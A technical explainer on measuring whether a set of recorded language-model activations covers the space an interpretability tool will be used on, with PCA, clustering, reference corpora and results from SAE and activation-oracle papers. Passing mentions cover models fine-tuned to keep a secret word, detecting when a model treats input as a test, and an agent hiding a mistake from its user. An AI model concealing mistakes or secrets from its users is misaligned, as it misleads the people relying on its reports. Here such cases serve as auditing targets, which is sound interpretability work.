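# Checking whether a set of model activations covers the representation space

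## What an activation corpus is and what it means to cover a space

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, this vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one layer for one token.

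Interpretability researchers try to work out what these vectors encode, and many of their tools are neural networks that learn from large numbers of activations. An activation corpus is the set of activations used to train such a tool, together with the texts that produced them. The choice of texts determines which activations the corpus contains. For example, a corpus built from English news articles gives the tool few examples of the activations that a model computes while it debugs a program or answers a question in Korean. A coverage check looks for gaps like these in the corpus.

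The check examines the activations, not just a list of topics, because texts with varied wording can still produce similar activations. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) argues that the usual measures of text diversity, such as counts of distinct word sequences, give only weak signals of the features that determine how well a model performs after training on the texts.

### How researchers build the corpus

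To build an activation corpus, researchers run texts through a model with fixed weights, record the vector at a chosen layer for chosen tokens, and store each vector with the text up to that token. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) did this for three small models. They truncated documents from the Pile, a public text collection, to 1,024 tokens, picked token positions at random without repeats, and recorded one million residual-stream vectors per layer. They ran the models on continuous text rather than isolated tokens, so each vector reflects the words before its token.

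*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) includes one of its training texts, an account of arrests at the Korean court in 1519. The researchers cut the text off mid-name, so it ends "is described in detail in the Annals of the Jos". The model processes the text up to the cut, and the researchers copy the vector for the last token from a layer past the middle. This vector can carry much more than the letters "Jos", because earlier layers have mixed in information from the preceding words. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then summarized what a language model would need to keep track of at that point: the rest of the dynasty's name must follow, the style is that of a formal chronicle, and the story concerns factional conflict. The summary is an informed guess, because Claude saw only the text and not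 the vector. The vector, text and summary together make one entry in the corpus.

The activation vector is different at each token, so a single document yields hundreds of activations, all from the same subject and style. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) took 250 tokens from each of 40 million contexts and shuffled the vectors so that every training batch mixed many texts. This gave them 10 billion vectors, recorded inside the single layer of a very small model and not in the residual stream. Storage soon becomes a limit, and any corpus is a sample whose contents someone has to choose. Liu and Han put the saved activations for Gemma Scope, a public collection of hundreds of interpretability dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, at roughly 20 pebibytes, or more than 20 million gigabytes.

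### What the tools learn from it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns during training. In the notation of Bricken and colleagues,

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where x is the activation, b a constant vector, dᵢ a direction of length one, and fᵢ(x) a number, never negative, that gives the strength of direction i in x. Each such direction is a feature. Training lowers the squared distance between x and the sum, plus a penalty on the total of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. The dictionary can be far larger than the vector: the team trained SAEs with up to 131,072 features on vectors of 512 numbers. Only the vectors enter the training. The stored texts come back afterwards, when someone reads the passages on which a feature is strongest and gives it a name. Features that seldom occur in the corpus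 are probably harder for the SAE to find, which is one reason the team used so much data.

An activation explainer is a language model trained to put activations into words, and the stored texts supply the right answers for its training. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models, called oracles, to answer questions about activations. Each question contains placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers rescale a recorded activation to the length of each placeholder's vector and add it to that vector. The roughly one million training examples include questions about the instructions a model had received, yes/no questions such as whether a review is positive, and a task of predicting up to 20 tokens before or after those whose activations were recorded. The prediction task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. In *Building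 Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) replaced the web text in this task with reasoning written by the target model, partly because people use oracles on such text, and measured a small gain.

A natural language autoencoder doesn't use questions. One language model turns an activation into a short description, a second turns the description back into an activation, and reinforcement learning rewards descriptions from which the second model can rebuild the original. About 95 percent of the corpus that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used for this resembled pretraining text, the general writing on which language models first learn, and the rest came from transcripts of earlier Claude models. For the open models in the same project, they gave activations from chat data half the weight during reinforcement learning. That one team used such different mixtures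 for the same method suggests that the composition of a corpus is still largely a matter of judgement.

Anthropic writes that an activation oracle answers only the questions someone thinks to ask, while an SAE can, at least in principle, decompose an activation exhaustively. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that SAE features can have "unpredictable coverage gaps".

### Directions and clusters in two dimensions

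Suppose each activation consisted of only two numbers. You could then plot each one as a dot on a sheet of paper, and the corpus would be a cloud of dots.

Principal component analysis (PCA) describes the shape of the cloud. It finds the direction along which the dots vary most, then the direction at right angles to it, and gives the variance along each, meaning the average squared distance from the cloud's centre in that direction. For example, four dots at (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) form a cloud that is long along the rising diagonal, where the variance is 9, and short along the falling diagonal, where it is 1. The first principal component accounts for 90 percent of the variance and the second for 10 percent. The procedure is the same with thousands of numbers per activation, but there can be thousands of components.

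Clustering describes where the dots gather. In k-means, the most common method, the user picks a number k and places k centres among the dots. The algorithm assigns every dot to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its dots, and repeats until the centres stop moving. The final centres divide the paper into k regions, and the user can count the dots in each.

The counts can be very uneven. *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026) describes a k-means run with 32 clusters on FineWeb, a corpus of English web text with 118 billion tokens. Most clusters held between 2 and 6 billion tokens, but one held 0.21 million, about 0.0002 percent of the total. The researchers then assigned the questions of ARC, a science benchmark, to the same clusters and concluded that scientific knowledge is mainly in one cluster. They clustered training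 text rather than activations, but a coverage check also fixes the centres on one collection and counts how many items from a second collection fall in each cluster.

### Three meanings of coverage

People use "coverage" for three different claims, and one can be true of a corpus when another is false. Coverage of directions means the corpus varies along every direction the model uses. Coverage of regions means the corpus has examples in every region where activations cluster. Coverage of features means the corpus contains every feature or behaviour of interest, such as the model representing its input as a likely test.

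Writers easily switch between these meanings. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026), a study of repairing a corrupted model by training it towards an intact one, defines the covered region as "an empirical, distributional notion" and explicitly not as a linear subspace. Elsewhere it places the repair exactly on the span of the training representations, which is a linear subspace.

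An activation corpus can have a higher variance than the full set it is meant to cover and still miss part of that set. For example, 500 dots could represent everything the tool will be used on, with a tight clump of 100 in the middle of a square and another 100 at each corner. Each corner is one unit left or right and one unit up or down from the middle. A corpus with only the four corner clumps has a variance of about 1.0 in each direction, compared with 0.8 for the full set, because the missing dots were the ones closest to the centre. Counting the dots around each of the five cluster centres gives 100, 100, 100, 100 and 0, which shows that the middle clump is missing.

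Coverage of regions does not guarantee coverage of directions either. In a plot of two tall, narrow clumps of dots side by side, a corpus built only from the dots at mid-height includes examples from both clumps but has no vertical variation.

Features are harder still. If a model packs 131,072 features into 512 dimensions, then 512 of them, suitably chosen, are enough to make a corpus vary in every direction, and the other 130,560 could be absent. Clusters are finer than directions but still coarse: a cluster may hold thousands of texts and lack one rare behaviour whose activations lie close by. Li and colleagues give this kind of coverage an exact form. They pass a large anchor dataset through an SAE and list the features relevant to their task that at least one text activates above a threshold. Then they do the same for the dataset under study:

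feature activation coverage = (relevant features active in the dataset) / (relevant features active in the anchor set)

They found that SAE features were a better guide to what new texts to generate than clusters of ordinary embeddings. But they were generating post-training data for language models, and the measure has a problem when the aim is to train an interpretability tool. It requires a finished SAE, which was itself trained on some activation corpus. If the SAE never learned a feature, the measure can't show that a corpus lacks it. Directions and clusters don't require a trained SAE, so they are the natural place to start, even though they answer a weaker question.

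### Why almost all of the space is empty

Defining a gap as any part of the space without activations is useless in high dimensions, because nearly all of the space is empty however large the corpus is. Cutting each axis once gives four cells in two dimensions and eight in three. In 33 dimensions it gives about 8.6 billion, already more than the roughly 8 billion vectors on which Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs. Those vectors have 512 dimensions, for which the number of cells has 155 digits.

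Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, study when new points fall inside a dataset's convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses the data. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the dataset has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points, or some 11 trillion at d = 100. They also tested random subsets of the 512 numbers that a trained image network uses to represent each ImageNet photograph. The hull of a million training images contained 90 percent of test images when they used 10 numbers, 26 percent with 20, and 1 percent with 30. The experiments are on images, but the obstacle is geometric and applies to activations as well. It depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data, so it remains even if the data follow a thin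 curve that winds through many dimensions.

Image networks still classify new photographs well, and Balestriero and colleagues conclude that lying outside the hull is not a sign of failure. A coverage check therefore can't use the hull as its border. It also can't rely on a two-dimensional plot. They ran eight popular methods for reducing data to two dimensions on the corners of a high-dimensional cube, where every corner lies outside the hull of the others, and the resulting plots didn't show this.

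Most of the emptiness is also harmless, because a fixed model produces only certain vectors and no text will ever reach some regions. An empty region matters when the model produces activations there in actual use. Finding such regions requires a reference corpus, a separate and broader set of recorded activations that represents those the tool will be used on. A gap is a region that the reference corpus occupies but the activation corpus barely covers or misses. The same region can be a gap for a tool for auditing coding agents and irrelevant to one for studying poetry.

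### The procedure in five steps

1. Choose a reference. Collect texts that resemble the intended use and record their activations from the same model and layer, with the same rule for picking tokens and the same scaling. Otherwise a difference between the two corpora may come from the recording.
2. Measure spread. Run PCA and compare how much the two corpora vary along each direction.
3. Measure occupancy. Fit cluster centres to the reference corpus, assign the activation corpus to the same centres, and look for clusters that hold much of the reference and little of the corpus.
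4. Fill the gaps. Read the reference texts in the thin clusters, find or write more texts like them, run these through the model, and keep the ones whose activations land where they should.
5. Test. Train the tool once on the old corpus and once on a new one of equal size that includes the added texts, and compare the results on activations that neither corpus contains.

Li and colleagues follow much the same order but use features instead of clusters. They compare a seed dataset with an anchor set, list the missing features, generate texts for them, discard any text that fails to activate its feature, and test the fine-tuned model. Their method has no step that measures spread. A method that uses clusters has to measure it early, because k-means assigns activations by distance, and a few directions with very large variance can determine almost every assignment.

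## What missing data does to a tool, and how to choose a reference corpus

A gap in an activation corpus matters only if it makes the tool worse. Researchers have tested this for activation explainers and for SAEs, usually by changing the training texts and measuring the effect. Most of these experiments also changed something else, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

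### Activation explainers trained on more kinds of data

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. About 64,000 are questions about a chat model's system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation starts. Another 336,000 are yes/no questions from seven existing datasets, and 600,000 train the oracles to predict nearby tokens, a task called context prediction. Half of the texts for context prediction come from FineWeb and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots.

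The researchers trained one oracle on the system-prompt questions alone, one on both kinds of question and one on everything, and compared them with an untrained model. The oracle trained on everything scored best in ten of the twelve combinations of target model and test, and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two.

The tests were quite unlike the training. In one, the researchers had fine-tuned the target model to hint at a secret word without ever stating it, and the oracle had to name the word. In another, they fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name and asked for facts such as the person's favourite food. For the open models, accuracy on this test rose from about 5 percent without training to about 14 percent with the full training set.

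The extra data didn't help every model. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent on the biographies, but all its trained versions scored about the same. On the secret-keeping tests with Gemma and Llama models, an oracle trained on system-prompt questions alone matched the best earlier methods that read activations. However, its results were sensitive to the learning rate. On a test of inferring the user's gender, it scored 91 percent with the best learning rate and 65 percent with the second best.

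Each added dataset also adds examples, so the gains could come from quantity alone. To check this, Karvonen and colleagues ran a test on Qwen3-8B that held the number of examples fixed:

| Training set | System-prompt and yes/no questions | Context prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 400,000 | 0 | 400,000 |
| Reduced full mixture | 160,000 | 240,000 | 400,000 |
| Full mixture | 400,000 | 600,000 | 1,000,000 |

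The reduced mixture beat the questions-only set on most measures, although it had less than half as many questions. Variety therefore helped at a fixed size. The full mixture did best overall, so more data helped too.

But the test doesn't isolate the effect of the texts, because context prediction added a new task as well as web pages and conversations. An oracle might improve because it was trained on activations from more of the space, or because predicting the surrounding words teaches it to extract more from any activation. The test also covers only Qwen3-8B, the model on which added data had helped most in the earlier comparison.

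### What the 2026 follow-up changed

Bauer and colleagues switched from web text to the target model's own reasoning and kept the prediction task the same, so their comparison comes closer to testing the effect of the texts. The switch raised the chance-adjusted score on their benchmark of eleven tests from 0.244 to 0.274, with each figure averaged over three training runs.

Even this small gain is hard to interpret. Several of the eleven tests are about the model's reasoning, so the new corpus resembles the tests more than the old one did. Bauer and colleagues also describe the original texts as pretraining data only, whereas Karvonen and colleagues list chats for half of them. If the baseline had no chats, it was easier to beat than the original recipe would have been.

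A new set of questions made a larger difference. Bauer and colleagues thought many of the old system-prompt questions couldn't be answered from an activation, which would teach an oracle to guess. For the new set, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a piece of the target model's reasoning in two and write a question about the second half. The question had to be hard to answer from the first half's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. This change alone raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310.

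The complete recipe scored 0.435. It also gives the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers and adds them more strongly, so not all of that gain comes from data. Bauer and colleagues call the capability gains marginal but the improvements in everyday use, such as less vague answers, substantial. Their reasoning corpus was disproportionately mathematics, which they consider "probably not optimal", and they suggest a more diverse corpus for future work.

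They also found that missing data can do harm late in training. When they trained on one task after another instead of mixing them, the oracle lost abilities it had already acquired. They recommend that at least 10 percent of the data at every stage come from other tasks. A coverage check on the whole corpus would miss this problem, because the corpus contains all the tasks and the problem is their order.

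Missing data doesn't always make an explainer useless. Karvonen and colleagues never trained their oracles on activations from fine-tuned models, yet the full oracle named the secret word in 21 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that reads activations. A gap shows where a tool has had little or no training, but not whether it fails there.

### SAEs and the frequency of a concept

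An SAE has a fixed number of features, and training tends to assign them to whatever reduces the total error most. A concept can therefore appear in the corpus and still get no feature, because it's too rare to affect the total error much.

Two results from 2024, both cited in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025), are early evidence that the data limit what an SAE learns. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name all the London boroughs, but they found features for only about 60 percent of them in an SAE with 34 million features. They estimated that an SAE needs about a billion features to learn a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Kissane and colleagues studied how chat models refuse requests, and found that SAEs learned features for refusal when trained on chat data but not when trained on pretraining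 text.

The two cases need different remedies. The borough case probably depends on frequency and dictionary size. Chatbot refusals are rare in ordinary web text, so a larger sample of it may add very few.

O'Neill and colleagues followed this up by training SAEs on medical text only. They used about 195,000 medical questions with their answers, or roughly 50 million tokens, and recorded activations at layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models. They compared the results with Gemma Scope SAEs, which learned from a broad mix of text. Their main measure is the share of variance that the SAE reproduces:

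1 − Var(x − x̂) / Var(x)

where x is the activation and x̂ the SAE's reconstruction of it. The medical SAEs reproduced about 15 to 20 percent more variance than Gemma Scope, at every level of sparsity tested.

The features also differed. Examples from a medical SAE include infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur and the hair cells of the inner ear. The Gemma Scope examples include the word "often", the articles "a" and "an", and forms of the verb "get". The descriptions in both lists score above 0.9 on a test of how well they predict where the feature is active, so a high score doesn't mean that an SAE has captured the subject.

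O'Neill and colleagues then tried to predict each SAE's error from the original activation with a linear map. If the map predicts the error well, the SAE has left out structure that more features could in principle have represented. The medical SAEs' errors were less predictable, which suggests that these SAEs missed less of this structure.

These results are for medical text. An SAE trained only on such text would probably do worse on news or code, though the experiment doesn't show how much worse. The results do suggest that a subject's share of the corpus matters, not just its presence. If a concept occurs once in every 100,000 tokens of medical writing, a medical corpus of 50 million tokens contains it about 500 times. A general corpus of the same size that is 1 percent medical contains it about 5 times, which gives an SAE far less training signal for the concept. A coverage check should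 therefore compare shares as well as look for empty regions.

Activation oracles improved when researchers added new kinds of data, but SAEs of a fixed size improved on one subject when researchers removed all other subjects from the corpus. Filling a gap in an SAE's corpus can therefore make the SAE worse on other subjects unless its dictionary also grows, which is a reason not to fill gaps unrelated to the tool's purpose.

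### Features that nobody can score

The choice of texts also affects what researchers can learn about a finished SAE. To judge its features, they usually have one language model describe a feature from texts that activate it, and a second model test the description on other texts. The first model can't describe a feature that none of the chosen texts activate.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the results depend on the evaluation corpus. It used SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, both trained on the Pile, and evaluated them on the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code, with 10,000 passages of 32 tokens each.

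The researchers picked 300 features of the Pythia SAE at random. On the Pile, 258 of them had at least one activating passage, compared with 236 on C4, 223 on code and 215 on Wikipedia. Only 190 had one on all four corpora. For Apertus, 264 of the sampled features were active on at least one corpus, 244 on the Pile and 189 on all four, so the other three corpora activated 20 features that the Pile sample missed. When the researchers required ten activating passages per feature instead of one, the number of Apertus features active on at least one corpus fell from 264 to 130.

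A requirement like this removes the features with the fewest examples, so the scores describe only the more common ones. A report that an SAE's features are easy to interpret may therefore leave out the rare features someone wanted the tool for.

Even for features with examples, the scores changed a lot between corpora. Van der Ben and colleagues measured the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. This share would be 1 if every feature kept its score across corpora, but for Pythia it was between 0.03 and 0.15, depending on the scoring method. The ten best features on the Pile and the ten best on C4 overlapped less than two random selections would, although both corpora are largely general web text.

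Not all of this is due to the corpora. When the researchers drew different example passages from the Pile alone, the same share was between −0.02 and 0.35. Small samples are noisy, and two samples of one corpus can differ almost as much as samples of two corpora. Van der Ben and colleagues also cite earlier work that found the choice of training dataset has little effect on such scores. This is consistent with the medical results, because the scores rate descriptions of the features an SAE has and don't account for any it lacks.

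### Why a reference from the same source reveals nothing

A common habit in machine learning is to split a dataset at random and test on the part held back. This doesn't work for a coverage check. Suppose a company wants to use a tool on customer chats in Korean, and the activation corpus is web text of which 1 percent is Korean. If the reference corpus is a second random sample of the same web text, about 1 percent of it is Korean too. For every cluster k,

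share of the reference in k ≈ share of the activation corpus in k

If the reference corpus comes from the same source as the activation corpus, each cluster's share of one is close to its share of the other, so the ratio of the two shares is close to 1 everywhere, no matter what the source lacks. The tool's error on held-out data can also be low because the held-out data omit the same things. With recorded customer chats as the reference, the Korean clusters might hold 90 percent of the reference and 1 percent of the activation corpus, which makes the gap obvious.

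Corpora with different names can share a source. FineWeb, C4 and part of the Pile all derive from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Explainer projects also reuse one another's data. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) presents an explainer that reads the activations of several models. Its training corpus has 17 sources, including Wikipedia snippets, scientific abstracts, news, tweets, user messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M and datasets from the Activation Oracles project. Using this mixture as a reference might reveal that the Activation Oracles corpus lacks scientific abstracts, but the datasets common to both would look well covered even if neither project had chosen them well.

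A second sample from the same source is still useful for measuring noise. Comparing it with the activation corpus shows how much the shares differ by chance, and only larger differences deserve attention. This precaution is worthwhile because van der Ben and colleagues found instability between draws.

### What to put in the reference corpus

The best starting point is a list of the situations in which people will use the tool, with real texts from each. Logs of actual use are better than public datasets with the right label, because a dataset with a broad label can come mostly from one narrow source. For example, O'Neill and colleagues describe their corpus as medical text, but about 94 percent of it comes from one collection of medical entrance exam questions. As a reference for a tool that will read patient records, it would leave out abbreviations, typing errors, test results and most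 of what doctors write.

It is usually better for a reference corpus to be too broad than too narrow. A corpus that is too broad reveals some gaps that don't matter, but someone can read the texts in a sparsely covered region and decide to ignore it. They can't do this for gaps hidden by a narrow corpus, because it contains no texts from those regions.

**Languages.** FineWeb is English, and so are nearly all the yes/no questions that Karvonen and colleagues used. Other languages enter their corpus mainly through the chats. One of their tests is whether the oracle can tell if a sentence is in a given language, but an oracle that recognises Dutch may still be unable to explain what a Dutch text is about. A reference should include every language the tool will be used on, with the same kinds of text in each. If the only Korean texts are chats and the only English texts are news articles, a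 gap could be due to either the language or the type of text. Including translations of the same texts makes it easier to tell which.

**Chats and agent transcripts.** Web pages normally lack the markers that separate the turns of a conversation, and they contain few instructions to an assistant. Chat collections have both, but the replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from many chatbots, not just the model under study, and a corpus of only user messages has no replies. If people will use the tool on what the model writes, the reference corpus needs text written by that model. This applies especially to agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling programs and reading the results. Their transcripts contain plans, commands, error messages and repeated attempts, which are rare in ordinary chats.

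**Code.** Public code collections consist mostly of finished files. When a model is debugging, its input includes half-written functions, failed tests and logs, often with plain English remarks between them. Code and prose also can't substitute for each other. In the Pythia experiment, 35 of the 258 features active on the Pile did not activate on any passage in the code sample.

**Long contexts.** *Universal Activation Verbalizer* limits each text to 64 tokens, which is a few sentences. Van der Ben and colleagues used 32 tokens, and O'Neill and colleagues 1,024. In an agent transcript of 50,000 tokens, more than 99.8 percent of the activations come after the 64th token. Activations from a short text can't show how the model represents an instruction that appeared 20,000 tokens earlier. A reference made from the same short extracts as the activation corpus can't reveal this gap, even if the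 extracts come from the right documents. At least part of the reference should therefore be complete transcripts, with activations from the beginning, middle and end.

**Token positions.** The choice of tokens within a text can matter as much as the choice of text. Karvonen and colleagues found that an oracle generalized poorly if its training activations always came from the same position, such as the token just before the end. So for yes/no questions with a single activation, they picked a token at random from the last five before the end. On the secret-word test, the oracle trained only on system-prompt questions scored 4.4 percent when given the activations of the whole prompt and 21.6 percent when given only the activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A reference that samples tokens at random from long texts will contain very few of these markers, so it's worth recording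 them separately.

Some information is spread over many tokens. Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 when it was given the last activation and 2.10 when it was given the last 50. A coverage check that treats each activation separately can't show whether the corpus contains the right sequences. For a tool that reads sequences, the reference corpus should keep neighbouring activations together, even if they are later clustered individually.

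**Layer.** Coverage at one layer doesn't establish coverage at another, because activations from the same texts can be far apart at one layer and close together at another. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on activations from 25, 50 and 75 percent of the way through the model. At depths not used in training, the oracles did well on yes/no questions at 33 and 66 percent but much worse at 0 and 10 percent. The early layers may contain less of the relevant information, so this drop is not clear evidence of a coverage gap. Training on a layer also doesn't guarantee good results there. On the secret-keeping tests, the oracles did better with activations from 50 percent depth than from 75 percent, although they were trained on both. Researchers can use one set of reference texts for all layers, but they should record and compare the activations at each layer the tool will read.

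**Fine-tuned versions.** If auditors will use the tool on fine-tuned versions of the model, the reference should also include activations from those versions. These should form a separate part, recorded on the same texts as the original model's activations, so that any difference between the two parts comes from the fine-tuning and not from the texts.

### How large the reference should be

A reference corpus can only reveal a gap if it contains examples of what is missing. If a kind of text makes up a share p of all documents in use, and the reference has n documents drawn at random, the chance that it includes none of them is

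(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a behaviour occurs in one transcript out of 10,000, a reference corpus of 10,000 transcripts has a 37 percent chance of missing it. With 50,000 transcripts, the chance falls below 1 percent. Taking more tokens from each transcript doesn't help, because the extra activations come from the same transcripts.

When a rare case matters, such as an agent hiding a mistake from its user, collecting examples of it on purpose is more efficient than enlarging the whole sample. This makes the case more common in the reference corpus than in real use, so each activation should keep a label for its source. Researchers can then check each source separately, and weight the sources by actual use when they need a figure for the whole corpus.

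## Measuring spread with principal components

Researchers can use a reference corpus to check whether the activation corpus varies as widely as it should, usually with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA on the activation corpus alone shows how varied that corpus is, but finding the directions it lacks requires a further calculation that includes the reference corpus.

### The calculation in order

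The sample should come from as many documents as possible, because activations from one document tend to resemble each other. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, sampled from an image classifier that computes a vector for each position in a photograph. They took one vector from a random position in each of a million photographs. Always using the centre would have biased the sample towards whatever usually appears there. The equivalent for text is to take one random token, or a few, from each document.

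The next step is to subtract each coordinate's mean, taken over all the activations. Otherwise, the first component may mostly point from zero towards the centre of the cloud and reveal little about how the activations differ. Subtracting the mean of the numbers within each activation is a different operation. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that it generally gives a different dimensionality.

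Scaling determines which differences between activations most affect the measured spread. Leaving the activations unscaled gives long vectors more weight, which suits an SAE trained to reduce squared error on those same vectors. Dividing each activation by its length keeps only its direction. *Concept-Guided Prompting Strategies Increase Diversity in LLM-Generated Recipe Populations* (2026) does this with text embeddings before subtracting the mean. Dividing by length would also suit activation oracles, because Karvonen and colleagues rescale every activation before the oracle receives it.

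Researchers can also divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates contribute equally. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) does this with survey answers from people and language models, to compare how the answers vary together regardless of how much they vary in total. A coverage check needs to divide both corpora by the same standard deviations, preferably the reference corpus's, because dividing each corpus by its own would remove some of the difference in spread that the check is meant to measure.

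A few extreme activations can distort the result. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured spread in several language models and excluded the rare activations whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean. Any such cut-off should apply to both corpora. A cut-off may not be enough in models with massive activations. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two components can hold most of the variance at some layers of these models.

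The covariance matrix then records how each pair of coordinates varies together:

C = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ

where xᵢ is an activation, x̄ the mean and n the number of activations. For a model with 4,096 coordinates, C has about 16.8 million entries, however many activations go into it. A program can add them up batch by batch and discard the activations as it goes, which avoids the storage problem.

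The principal components are the unit eigenvectors vⱼ of C, which satisfy C vⱼ = λⱼ vⱼ. The eigenvalue λⱼ is the variance along vⱼ. With the eigenvalues sorted from largest to smallest, each component's share of the variance is pⱼ = λⱼ / Σᵢ λᵢ, and the cumulative explained variance of the first k components is p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ.

### Four summaries of the eigenvalues

Thousands of eigenvalues are hard to compare directly, so researchers usually reduce them to one or two numbers:

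- The **top-k share** is the cumulative explained variance of the first k components.
- The **number of components for 90 percent** is the smallest k whose share reaches 0.9.
- The **participation ratio** is (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ², which equals 1 / Σpⱼ². It is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and m if m directions share it equally.
- The **effective rank** is exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ), the exponential of the entropy of the shares. It has the same two limits but gives more weight to the many small components.

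The four dots in the earlier example have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, which give a participation ratio of 1.22 and an effective rank of 1.38.

The effective rank has two versions. *It's the Geometry, Not the Model* (2026), a study of brain scans, calculates the shares from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, as above. Wang and colleagues calculate them from the singular values of the centred activations, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes the shares more even, so the second version is never lower than the first and can be much higher.

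The choice of summary can change the conclusion. Suppose one direction accounts for half of the variance in one corpus, while ten directions share that half equally in another. In both corpora, 500 other directions share the remaining half.

| Summary | One direction holds half | Ten directions share half |
|---|---|---|
| Top-10 share | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Components for 90 percent | 401 | 410 |
| Participation ratio | 4.0 | 39.2 |
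| Effective rank from eigenvalues | 45 | 141 |
| Effective rank from singular values | 457 | 448 |

The participation ratio differs by a factor of ten between the two corpora, while the share of variance in the top 10 components and the number of components needed to reach 90 percent of the variance hardly change. The effective rank computed from singular values puts the corpora in the opposite order. An effective rank of around 90 percent of the dimensions, which Wang and colleagues report for the residual stream, doesn't mean the variance is nearly even. It's safest to publish the whole cumulative curve, along with the participation ratio and the exact formula for any effective rank.

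### A limit on the top components

A simple rule for an activation corpus is that the top principal components shouldn't hold too much of the variance. There appears to be no published standard limit. A team might require the top 10 components to hold less than 40 percent, though that figure is only illustrative. The share that the top components hold in the reference corpus is a better guide than any fixed number, because a model's activations may be concentrated even on very varied text.

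The rule detects a corpus that varies in only a few ways, such as thousands of texts written from one template. Stolte and Fetzer (2026) provide an example in *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity*. They had language models write German conversations between patients and medical staff about sexually transmitted infections. An early version of their generator produced 51 dialogues, and the full version produced 401. For each dialogue, the full version also chose a conversation style, a setting and other properties at random, and planned the order of topics. They then used a separate model to turn every sentence into a vector, averaged the vectors within each dialogue and ran PCA on the averages.

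With 51 dialogues from each version, the participation ratio was 9.2 for the early version and 23.3 for the full one. The more varied dialogues were also better training data. A language model that filled in a medical form from a conversation got 52.5 percent of the fields right before training, 57.5 percent after training on the 51 early dialogues and 64.8 percent after training on the 51 from the full version. This comparison used one training run per set and 28 test dialogues. It is also only indirect evidence about interpretability tools, because the model was extracting facts from text rather than reading activations.

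The number of directions in which texts vary is also separate from the distance between them. The early dialogues were slightly farther apart on average (0.089 compared with 0.076) but varied in fewer directions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They had 15 language models write 50 metaphors each about twelve topics. About 80 percent of the responses on time compared it to a river, and time was the least diverse topic as measured by the similarity of each model's own responses. But it was one of the two most diverse topics by effective rank and participation ratio, because the small differences between the responses pointed in many directions. A report on spread should therefore also give the total variance, which is the sum of the eigenvalues.

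A larger problem is that PCA fitted to a corpus describes only that corpus. If the corpus contains no code, a direction along which only code varies has no variance and adds nothing to the four summaries. The remaining variance can still be spread evenly over hundreds of directions, so the corpus passes the check. Wang and colleagues measured an effective rank of 2,000 at the middle layer of Qwen3-8B on code from GitHub. Nobody could tell from that figure alone that the same layer reaches 3,140 on a broad Chinese text collection, or which directions account for the difference.

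The rule can make a better corpus look worse. When Stolte and Fetzer added the 51 early dialogues to the 401 others, the participation ratio fell from 41.5 to 31.1, although the combined set contained everything in the smaller one. The difference between the two groups accounted for 9 percent of the total variance and lay almost entirely along the first component. Adding a kind of text that the corpus lacked can lower the ratio in the same way, because the new text may add one direction with high variance.

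### Comparing the corpus with the reference

To find out what a corpus lacks, researchers can test how well its principal components describe the reference. They fit PCA to the activation corpus, keep the top k components, and calculate how much of the reference variance lies outside them:

leftover share = 1 − (Σⱼ vⱼᵀ C_ref vⱼ) / (total variance of the reference)

The sum runs over the top k components of the activation corpus, and vⱼᵀ C_ref vⱼ is the variance of the reference along vⱼ.

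Even the reference's own top components leave some of its variance unexplained, so a leftover share of 20 percent isn't evidence of a gap on its own. Researchers compare it with the leftover share for a random sample of the reference that has as many documents and activations as the activation corpus. They fit PCA to this sample and calculate both leftover shares on the rest of the reference, because components fitted to a sample describe that sample better than other data. If the corpus's leftover share is clearly larger than the sample's, the corpus lacks directions that are present in the reference.

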